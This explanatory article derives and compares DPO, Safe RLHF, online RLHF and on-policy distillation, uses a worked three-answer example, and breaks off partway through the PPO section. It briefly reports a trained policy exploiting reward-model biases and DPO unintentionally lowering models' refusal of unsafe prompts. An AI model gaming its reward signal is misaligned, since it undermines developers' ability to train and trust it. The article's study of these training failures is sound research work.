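# DPO, Safe RLHF, online RLHF and on-policy distillation: how they differ and what each does to a language model's outputs

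## The preference stage and the mathematics the four methods share

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in stages, and the last is usually the preference stage, which shifts a model that can already follow instructions toward answers that a judge rates higher. The judge may be a group of human raters, a second model fitted to the raters' choices, or a stronger language model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), Safe RLHF, online RLHF and on-policy distillation can each be used for this stage. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model writes answers, receives a numerical score for each, and becomes more likely to write the ones that scored well.

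DPO, Safe RLHF, online RLHF and on-policy distillation are all based on a single formula, but the four labels do not describe the same kind of choice. Researchers often compare the methods as rivals, and a developer who can use only one does have to choose between them.

### From pretraining to the preference stage

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of general knowledge. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers then train it to reproduce good example answers to a set of prompts. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain why developers rarely stop there. Good example answers are expensive, and a fixed set of them does not adapt when the criteria change. Qualities such as tone or harmlessness also seldom have a single correct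 answer that someone could write out. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write the ideal one, so the next stage usually trains the model on comparisons.

On-policy distillation doesn't need comparisons, but this section includes it because developers use it at the same stage of training. Fu, Huang and colleagues describe it as increasingly common in the later training of reasoning models, and cite the public reports on the Chinese models Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5.

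The theory treats the language model as a *policy*, written π, where π(y) is the probability that the model gives the answer y to a given prompt. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Model Post-Training* that the model assigns a probability to each token given the prompt and all the tokens before it, and that the probability of the whole answer is the product of these. Training changes these probabilities without adding a list of rules or a store of approved answers.

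The *reference model*, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the policy from the start of the stage, usually the SFT model. Training penalises the policy for moving away from it. The reference model can change between rounds. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained their model in three rounds and used the result of each round as the reference for the next, so a policy that stayed close to its reference in the third round could still have moved far from the SFT model.

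### One prompt with three answers

To illustrate the formulas, suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked drain with household chemicals, and the model can give only three answers. Answer A gives full instructions without precautions, answer B gives full instructions with precautions, and answer C is a refusal.

The reference model gives A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2. Their rewards are 2, 1 and 0. These rewards measure only helpfulness, which is why the risky answer, A, has the highest. The sums below are easy with three answers but impossible to carry out for a real prompt, because a real model has too many possible answers to list.

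### From comparisons to scores

A *preference pair* consists of two answers to one prompt, one that the rater chose and one that the rater rejected. Liu and colleagues take their pairs from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. In one of them, a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The pair records only which answer the rater preferred, not by how much or whether either answer was good.

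To get from such pairs to scores, most methods rely on the *Bradley-Terry model*. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r(y), and that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. In the example, a rater prefers A to B with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73 and A to C with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88. A *reward model* is a network fitted to many such pairs so that its scores give the raters' choices the highest possible probability.

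Only differences between rewards enter the formula, so rewards of 12, 11 and 10 would predict the same choices as 2, 1 and 0, and a reward of zero has no meaning of its own. This doesn't matter for ranking answers, but a method that limits harm needs a fixed point from which to measure the limit. Dai and colleagues had raters mark each answer as safe or harmful in addition to comparing answers. These labels set the zero of their harm score (the *cost*) at the border between safe and harmful.

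Bradley-Terry also cannot represent cyclic preferences. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores reproduces their choices.

### Two directions of KL divergence

Keeping the policy near the reference requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are. All four methods use, openly or in disguise, the *KL divergence*:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), with the sum over all answers y.

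The KL divergence KL(p ‖ q) is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes its value. When π is the policy in training and q is the target, KL(π ‖ q) is the *reverse* KL, which averages over the policy's own answers, and KL(q ‖ π) is the *forward* KL, which averages over the target's answers.

The two directions of KL penalize different mistakes. Suppose the reference gives answer A a probability of 0.5 and two other answers 0.3 and 0.2. If a policy always gives A, the reverse KL is log(1/0.5), about 0.69, which is modest because the reference might also have written anything the policy writes. The forward KL is infinite because the policy never gives the other two answers, which make up half of the reference's probability. If another policy spreads some probability onto a fourth answer that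 the reference never gives, the reverse KL is infinite, but the forward KL may be quite small. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes reverse KL with the common term "mode seeking", meaning that a policy that cannot match the whole target tends to concentrate on one part of it and drop the rest. SFT corresponds to forward KL, so it pushes a model to cover whatever its example answers contain.

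### The objective and its optimum

The standard objective for the preference stage is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The positive number β sets how much the reward must rise to offset a given amount of drift. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was fitted on, so a policy that drifts far from them will find answers that score well without being good. Second, the penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

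Take β = 1 in the example. Leaving the model alone earns the reference's average reward, 1.3, with no penalty. Always giving A earns 2 − 0.69 = 1.31, hardly any better. The best policy must lie somewhere in between, and Rafailov and colleagues derive it in a few lines. First write out the KL term and take −β outside the sum:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) [ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β ].

Next, define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and dividing by the total, so that the results sum to one:

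π∗(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Taking logarithms gives log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β = log π∗(y) + log Z. Putting this into the bracket leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π∗).

Z depends on the reference and the rewards but not on π, so training can change only the last term. That term reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π∗, so the optimum is π∗, which is proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula by calculus, using a Lagrange multiplier to make the probabilities sum to one, and calls the result the base policy "exponentially tilted" by the reward.

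The weights for the three answers are 0.5·e² ≈ 3.69, 0.3·e ≈ 0.82 and 0.2, which add up to Z ≈ 4.71. Dividing each weight by Z gives the optimal policy: about 0.78 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.04 for C (these sum to 0.99 because of rounding). This policy scores log 4.71 ≈ 1.55, clearly higher than either policy above.

Answer B's probability nearly halves, even though its reward is positive and it is the answer most people would want from the model. Under the formula, an answer gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z, which is 1.55 here, so a decent answer loses probability when a higher-scoring rival is common enough. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor appears in each weight and in Z and cancels.

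A smaller β lets the optimum move further from the starting model. With β = 5 the optimal probabilities are about 0.57, 0.28 and 0.15, not far from where the model began. With β = 0.5 they are about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 as their default, which would give A more than 99.99% of the probability with rewards on this scale. Only the ratio r/β enters the formula, so the effect of a given β depends on how large the rewards are.

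If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, the optimal policy does too, whatever the answer's reward. The preference stage in this form therefore reweights what the model could already write. For distillation, Thinking Machines Lab concludes that SFT has to make new material possible before a reverse-KL method can select from it.

The derivation assumes that π can be any distribution. A real policy is a network with a fixed architecture, trained for a limited number of steps on a limited number of samples, so training may not reach π∗, the optimum of the objective.

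*Beyond RLHF* (2025) raises a more basic doubt about whether this optimum is worth aiming at. It observes that in ordinary statistics the regularising penalty should fade as data accumulate. If β fades here, the policy ends up giving one answer every time, which makes it a poor language model. If β does not fade, the penalty keeps the policy from matching the data. The paper instead proposes starting from an ideal target model and assumes that the odds of a rater preferring one answer to another follow the ratio of the two answers' probabilities under that target, raised to some power. Maximising reward is then no longer a goal in itself, and one of the resulting objectives is the RLHF objective with an added entropy term, which rewards the policy for keeping its answers spread out. This criticism does not affect the algebra above, but it weakens the idea that more preference data alone would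 bring the optimum closer to some correct distribution of answers.

### Where the answers come from

The description so far leaves open which answers the model trains on. *On-policy data* are answers sampled from the current version of the model in training. *Off-policy data* come from any other source, such as human writers, another model, or an earlier version of the same one. *Offline training* uses a fixed dataset collected before training begins, while *online training* keeps adding new data. Online training and on-policy data usually go together, but Zhao and colleagues rightly keep the two distinctions separate, since a developer who bought new answers from a stronger model every day would be training online with off-policy data.

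A fixed dataset can also become off-policy during training. In the original recipe for DPO, the developer samples pairs of answers from the reference model and has people label them. These answers are on-policy at the first training step but become less so as training changes the model. In practice, many developers skip the sampling and reuse public datasets of other models' answers. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared such answers with models' own answers to 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The model's own answer had a higher probability than the dataset's answer in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons, depending on the model.

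According to Zhao and colleagues, off-policy data can show a model behaviour that it would not yet produce reliably, while on-policy data show the mistakes it actually makes. These include what it does after a bad first sentence, which a stronger model's answers may never contain.

### Four labels for different kinds of choice

DPO is a loss, the quantity that training reduces. It inverts the formula for π∗ to compute rewards from the policy's own probabilities, so the policy can learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The loss can be applied to pairs written by anyone or by any model.

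"Online" describes where the answers come from. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated this choice in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They ran IPO, a loss closely related to DPO, in two versions with the same set of hyperparameters. One version drew its pairs of answers from a fixed dataset and the other from the current policy.

Unlike the other three methods, Safe RLHF maximises the helpfulness reward under a constraint that keeps the expected cost below a limit. A second network, the cost model, measures this cost by scoring answers for harm. Dai and colleagues sampled answers from the policy during training and kept a KL penalty, so their method is also a form of online RLHF.

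On-policy distillation differs in that its training signal comes from a second model, the teacher, so no one has to label preference pairs. The policy, here called the student, writes text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities on it. The student therefore determines where supervision falls, and the teacher supplies the target there (*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, 2026). *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* points out that learning from a teacher is separable from learning on one's own text, since SFT on answers written by the teacher is also distillation, but off-policy.

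*Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that on-policy distillation is a special case of the objective above. If the reward is log(π_teacher/π_ref) and β = 1, the optimum is π_ref multiplied by π_teacher/π_ref, which is π_teacher. Because π_ref cancels, any model could serve as the reference. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) works through the case where the teacher is itself the exact optimum of reward training from the same starting point. That teacher is the tilted reference, so in the example, a student that matched it exactly would also end at 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04, without using a reward model. If the teacher came from different training, the student would end at that teacher's probabilities instead.

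The table shows each method in its usual form. RLHF most often uses the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which typically trains an additional network to estimate expected reward.

| Method | Objective | Signal | Source of answers | Extra models needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Raise the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, both measured against the reference | Preference pairs | Usually a fixed dataset | Reference model |
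| Online RLHF | Maximise expected reward minus β times KL from the reference | Scores from a reward model fitted to preference pairs | The current policy | Reference model, reward model; with PPO, a value network |
| Safe RLHF | Maximise expected reward while expected cost stays under a limit, with a KL penalty | Separate helpfulness and harm scores, fitted to separate rankings plus safe/harmful labels | The current policy | Reference model, reward model, cost model; with PPO, value networks for reward and cost |
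| On-policy distillation | Minimise reverse KL to the teacher | The teacher's token probabilities | The current policy (the student) | Teacher |

Because the labels describe different choices, developers can combine them. Thinking Machines Lab turned existing reinforcement-learning code into on-policy distillation with essentially a one-line change, replacing the reference model in the KL penalty with the teacher. Miles, a training framework described by LMSYS (2026), supports distillation either alone, with the task reward set to zero, or as an extra term added to an ordinary reward. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) also keeps a reward and uses the teacher as the reference policy. Its optimum is the earlier formula for π∗ with π_teacher in place of π_ref, so training moves the student toward a version of the teacher tilted toward higher reward.

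DPO can also run on fresh answers, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. On four public datasets, Tang and colleagues found that the online version of their loss generally did better than the offline one at the same KL distance from the SFT model. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, reports the reverse for DPO itself. Its offline run rose to roughly 0.6 above the baseline by step 200 and stayed there, while its online run stayed within 0.2 of the baseline throughout. The paper's explanation is that the online policy learned to exploit the biases of an external reward model that scored its answers live. That may well explain those runs, but it cannot be a general rule about online training, because Tang and colleagues' online runs also took their labels from a separately trained preference model and still did better than the offline ones.

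## Direct preference optimisation: learning from fixed pairs of answers

DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without the reward model or the newly generated answers that standard RLHF uses. Its loss needs only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the two answers in each pair. According to *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF, DPO came out in May 2023 but caught on some months later, after people found suitable data and learned that it needs surprisingly low learning rates. Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron 4 340B and the Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 models all used DPO or a variant of it.

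### Deriving the loss

For a reward r, the policy with the best balance of reward and KL divergence is π∗(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Rafailov and colleagues used this formula in the other direction, asking for which reward a given policy would be optimal. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π∗(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

In the drain example with β = 1, answer A's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.784, and log(0.784/0.5) ≈ 0.45. Adding log Z ≈ 1.55 gives back A's reward of 2.

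Nobody can compute Z for a real prompt, but Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards. Write y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, and subtract:

r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) = β log(π∗(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β log(π∗(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)).

Both rewards contain the same β log Z, since both answers belong to the same prompt, so it cancels. Applying σ to the right-hand side gives the probability that a rater prefers y⁺, written entirely in terms of two language models. The last step is to put the policy in training, π, in the place of π∗ and to look for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. That means minimising

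L(π) = −log σ( β log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) ),

averaged over all the pairs in the dataset.

This is the same loss that developers use to fit a reward model, with β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the *implicit reward*, r̂(y). It is positive for answers the policy gives more often than the reference does and negative for those it gives less often. At the optimum of the example, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55, each 1.55 below the original reward. This constant shift does not change the predicted choices or the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that every reward consistent with Bradley-Terry matches some implicit reward up to such a shift, so the substitution does not restrict which preferences the method can represent.

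### The gradient and the role of β

Differentiating the loss for one pair gives

∇L = −β · σ(r̂(y⁻) − r̂(y⁺)) · [∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻)].

Training moves the parameters against this gradient. The bracket therefore raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one.

The σ factor weights each pair by the probability that the implicit rewards currently assign to the wrong order. At the first step the policy equals the reference, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Later, a pair that the policy orders correctly by a margin of 3 has a weight of about 0.05, and a pair that it orders wrongly by the same margin has a weight of about 0.95. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight. The weight depends only on how well the policy separates the two answers. Lambert points out that the basic loss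 ignores the strength of the rater's preference, so a slight preference counts as much as an overwhelming one.

A larger β holds the policy closer to the reference, as in the RLHF objective. A reward gap of 1 between two answers requires the policy to change the logarithm of their probability ratio by 1/β. The reference gives A 1.67 times as often as B, so if the gap is in A's favour, the target ratio is about 2.0 with β = 5, about 4.5 with β = 1 and about 12 with β = 0.5.

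β multiplies the gradient, so a larger β gives a larger update on the first step. But a larger β also makes the σ factor shrink faster once a pair is in the right order, and this soon outweighs the multiplication. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) likewise finds that when the policy already separates a pair better than the reference does, raising β weakens further updates on that pair.

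### Who writes the answers and who labels them

In Rafailov and colleagues' original recipe, people label the reference model's own answers, but their experiments departed from this. For summaries of Reddit posts, they reused human labels on the output of a different, similarly trained model. For dialogue, they used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, about 170,000 conversations that each end in two answers from an unidentified large model. They had no SFT model that matched those answers, so they made a reference model by fine-tuning a model on the chosen ones. For film reviews, they used a sentiment classifier instead of human raters.

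Open recipes now often use language models both to write the answers and to label them. Tülu 3 started from about 271,000 prompts, collected answers from strong models such as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and used GPT-4o to score them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and a lower-scoring answer the rejected one. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) estimated that the GPT-4o scoring cost about $10,000 and tested whether making the pairs requires such strong models.

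Their own recipe doesn't use a judge to choose between answers. Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct writes every chosen answer and the 1.5B version writes every rejected one, even though the smaller model sometimes does better. DPO on these pairs raised the 8B Tülu SFT model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 using the original Tülu 3 pairs. The 3B model that wrote the chosen answers averages only 57.5. GPT-4o preferred the 3B model's answer in 80.5% of the pairs, and training on the same pairs relabelled by GPT-4o gave an average of 62.9.

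SFT cannot use weak answers in this way. When Geng and colleagues filtered a public dataset down to answers from models weaker than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SFT on the chosen answers lowered that model's average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. They attribute this to the quality gap, or "delta", within each pair, because SFT copies the weak answer while DPO learns from the contrast between it and a weaker one. They also prove a version of the claim for logistic regression, where the difference between two teachers tends to point toward the correct classifier even if each teacher's labels would mislead the student.

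Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, applied Delta Learning to the Allen Institute for AI's fully open 7B and 32B models. Their reasoning model goes through SFT, then DPO on such contrasting pairs, then reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, and improves at each stage. For the ordinary chat version, they added multi-turn conversations and adjusted the lengths of the paired answers to encourage brevity. A model trained on a dataset like this learns whatever differs systematically between the chosen and rejected answers, including traits that no rater judged.

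A single pair of models may not be enough, though. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), DPO on answers from one pair of models lowered a 1B Olmo 2 model's benchmark average by 0.14%, averaged across the pairs tried. In another set of runs, single pairs produced an average gain of 0.55%, and a mixture of answers from many pairs produced a gain of 1.45%. Geng and colleagues' large gain therefore seems to depend on the particular models used.

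### What the pairs leave open

If the dataset in the drain example compares only A with B, raters choose A in 73% of the pairs, as expected from the reward difference of 1 between the two answers. The expected DPO loss is lowest when the implicit rewards of A and B also differ by 1, which with β = 1 means a ratio π(A)/π(B) of about 4.5. The two kinds of pair balance at that ratio because pairs in which A won make up 73% of the data and have a weight of 0.27, while pairs in which B won make up 27% and have a weight of 0.73.

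The refusal, C, does not appear in the loss, so all policies with the right ratio between the probabilities of A and B have the same loss, whatever probability they give to C.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Optimum of the RLHF objective | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Gradient descent with a separate score for each answer | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
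| A policy that mostly refuses | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 1.15 |

The third policy is what training would reach if each answer had its own independent score. DPO would then raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount, and leave C's unchanged. Even then, training would not reach the RLHF optimum, because no pair contains the information that C has a low reward. In a real network, all answers share the same parameters, so a training step on A and B also changes C's score, and the loss does not correct that change.

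β alone does not determine the KL distance in DPO, although Lambert describes that distance as static and set by β. All three trained policies in the table have β = 1 and the same loss, but the last is about six times as far from the reference as the RLHF optimum.

The case where A wins every comparison is more extreme but closer to practice, since a typical dataset contains each pair once, with one label. For any value of β, the loss then keeps falling as the ratio grows, so no finite ratio minimises it. Suppose training brings A to 0.10, B to 0.0001 and C to about 0.90. The ratio is then 1,000, and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to below 0.002. But A has lost four-fifths of its probability, even though the raters chose it every time. In practice, low learning rates, short training runs and the influence of other pairs limit how far the policy moves.

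A small experiment by Geng and colleagues shows this lack of a stopping point in a real model. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. They ran DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two. The trained model averaged 81.1, making almost every word a heading. DPO gave 1.1 when the pairs were reversed and 6.1 when both answers had the same number of headings, while SFT on the three-heading answers gave 4.4. DPO had extrapolated the difference between the chosen and rejected answers far beyond the number of headings in either. The same extrapolation lets DPO improve a strong model with weak answers, but it helps only as long as going further in that direction still makes answers better.

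### Likelihood displacement

The probability of chosen answers can fall during training even as the preference loss falls. Several groups had observed this before Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called it *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The paper calls it benign if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

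To find the cause, they tested DPO in a very simple setting, where the model responds to a statement with a single token that indicates whether it agrees. After a short round of SFT on the preferred token, they ran DPO on a single prompt with one pair of tokens. In every configuration they tested, the preferred token's probability dropped at some point in training. The average drop over ten prompts ranged from 0.21 to 0.96, depending on the configuration. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and most of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most.

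Their explanation is based on how a model scores tokens. Each token has a vector, and its score depends on how well that vector lines up with the model's internal state. A DPO step moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so their vectors overlap, and the subtraction removes the shared part. The remainder can line up better with the vector for an unrelated or opposite word than with the vector for "No".

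Full answers consist of many tokens, so Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure for them, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let s⁺ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the chosen answer and s⁻ the same sum over the rejected answer. The score is s⁺·s⁻ − ‖s⁺‖², and a higher score means more similar answers. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, each with a different level of CHES. Chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups, as DPO intends. A measure from earlier work, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict the losses.

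The consequences are most serious in their safety experiment. They tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred to non-refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so a general reward model chose the preferred one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

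In the drain example, A and B both comply, and probability can shift to a refusal. The reverse happened in this experiment, where most pairs contrasted two refusals and probability shifted to compliance. The models had written these answers themselves, so sampling the pairs from the model before training does not by itself prevent the problem. The experiment covered only two fairly small models and datasets in which most pairs held two answers of the same kind. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction following.

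DPO can also lower benchmark scores. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models, and only two made the Tülu SFT model worse. These two paired the 72B model's answers with those of the 32B and the 14B models. In both cases, the chosen and rejected answers became less probable together. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does the most harm when both answers are far better than what the model can write, because training then suppresses good behaviour. But pairing 32B answers with 14B answers did not make the model worse, so the strength of the answers cannot fully explain the harm.

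### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland attribute displacement to training that lowers the probability of the rejected answer. A language model turns token scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. When gradient descent lowers one token's probability, it raises every other token's score in proportion to that other token's current probability. The most likely of these other tokens therefore gains the most, and after normalisation the rest usually lose probability.

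If four tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down only the last, one large step gives roughly 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The second and third tokens lose about a third of their probability, although training didn't penalise them. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect* and show that it is worst when the rejected token was already unlikely.

DPO also pushes up the probability of the chosen answer. If both answers were single tokens after the same prompt, and each token had an independent score, the side effects of the two pushes would cancel. But real answers diverge after a few words, and the two pushes then act on predictions in different contexts, which leaves much of the squeeze in place.

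To see where the probability goes, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen models on 5,000 pairs from either Anthropic's dataset or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probability of many kinds of answer during training, including rephrasings of the chosen and rejected answers, and random strings of words. Almost all of these log-probabilities fell during DPO, including those of the chosen answers. The exception was the sequence made by taking the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen answer, whose log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. The chosen answers had risen only from −130 to −90 over the whole of SFT. DPO on fixed pairs thus strengthened whatever the model already favoured, which Ren and Sutherland suggest could explain why some models repeat phrases after this kind of training.

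### Remedies and their costs

Razin and colleagues compared three remedies on their refusal data. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, raised refusal rates above their starting level and required one pass of the model over the dataset. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but when they kept more, refusal rates dropped again. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen answer, prevented the drop while using all the pairs, but refusals increased less. With Delta Learning pairs, this term would probably do harm, since it trains the model to imitate answers weaker than its own. The third remedy, replacing the models' own answers with a varied set that people had labelled, avoided displacement but required collecting those labels.

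Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers are no longer unlikely when DPO starts to lower their probability. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with the standard model before either had DPO, 69% after four epochs of DPO and 67% after six. With Claude 3 as the judge, the figures were 47%, 60% and 54%. The extra training makes the model slightly worse at first, though DPO reverses this. On safety data, it would also mean first teaching the model to write the harmful answers.

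The two explanations suggest choosing different training pairs. Razin and colleagues want the answers in a pair to be clearly distinct. But if the rejected answer is very different from anything the model would write, it is the unlikely kind that causes squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, attributes squeezing to such "easy negatives". The loss on these pairs is already small, but the σ factor often does not shrink the push on the rejected answer enough. The safest pairs would therefore contain two answers that differ in substance, either of which the model might plausibly give.

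Other remedies change the loss. Lambert lists Cal-DPO and AlphaPO as simple variants that reduce displacement, but notes that the practical impact of displacement is still poorly understood. *SimPO* (2024) drops the reference model and uses β times the average log-probability per token as the reward. Its loss is −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) − γ), where γ is the margin by which the chosen answer's reward should exceed the rejected answer's. This ties the reward to what the model is likely to write. A DPO policy, by contrast, can give the chosen answer the higher implicit reward and still produce the rejected one more often, which *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes as common. SimPO's loss still depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, so both answers can lose probability while the loss falls.

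## Online RLHF: rewarding answers the model writes during training

DPO on pairs of A and B did not correct the refusal, C, because C never appeared in the data. In online RLHF, the policy writes new answers throughout training and a reward model scores them, so training can reward or penalise any answer the policy still gives fairly often.

Developers first collect preference pairs and fit a reward model to them. They then repeat a loop: sample prompts, generate answers with the current policy, score the answers with the reward model, subtract a penalty for departing from the reference model, and update the policy. The loop maximises the objective J(π) from the first section. The reward model usually stays fixed during the loop, which causes many of the method's problems.

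### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes replacing the layer that produces token probabilities with a linear layer that outputs a single number at the answer's last token. For a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, that number is a weighted sum of the 4,096 values in the model's final internal state. Liu and colleagues point out that fitting only these weights to preference pairs would be ordinary logistic regression. In practice, training also adjusts the rest of the network.

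The loss for one pair is the DPO loss with the reward model's scores in place of the implicit rewards:

L(r) = −log σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) ).

The loss is about 0.69 if both answers get the same score, 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. In the drain example, the average loss over the raters' choices is lowest when each answer scores one point more than the next, as with 2, 1 and 0.

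Reward models overfit easily. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), notes that comparisons from the same labelling task are highly correlated, and that the reward model overfit after a single pass over a shuffled set of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that training for four epochs instead of one brought no gain, while four times as much data helped substantially. Their reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

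### What one update does to an answer

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the basic update as the SFT gradient for an answer, multiplied by that answer's reward. Unlike in SFT, the policy writes the answer itself, and the reward determines how strongly training reinforces it.

Raw rewards make this noisy. If a small batch contained only B, its reward of 1 would make B more likely, even though B is worse than the policy's average answer. Most algorithms therefore subtract an estimate of the prompt's average reward from each answer's reward, and the difference is the answer's *advantage*. In the example, the reference model's average reward is 1.3, so the advantages in the first update are +0.7 for A, −0.3 for B and −1.3 for C.

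If each answer had its own independent score, the expected change in that score would be proportional to the answer's probability times its advantage. That gives +0.35 for A, −0.09 for B and −0.26 for C. One step of size 1 then moves the probabilities from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to about 0.62, 0.24 and 0.14. C becomes less likely because the policy writes it a fifth of the time and receives a reward of 0 each time.

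The KL penalty changes the reward to r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The penalty has no effect on the first step, when the policy and the reference are identical. After that step, with β = 1, the penalised rewards are 1.78, 1.22 and 0.39, and A's advantage has dropped from 0.70 to 0.32. At the optimum π∗, all three penalised rewards equal β log Z = 1.55, so every advantage is zero and the policy stops changing.

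Real answers have many tokens, so developers have to spread the reward over them. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) applies the reward model's score only at the last token and a KL penalty at every token. It uses a penalty coefficient, β, of 0.05, or 0.0325 with larger reward models. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used only 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their KL typically stayed below 100, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward, and they suspected they could have left it out.

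### PPO and GRPO

PPO, the algorithm in most of these studies, uses its value network to estimate the average reward. It also takes several gradient steps on each batch of answers, which could push the policy too far on the evidence of a few samples. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote the batch, and maximises

min( ρ · Adv, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Adv ),

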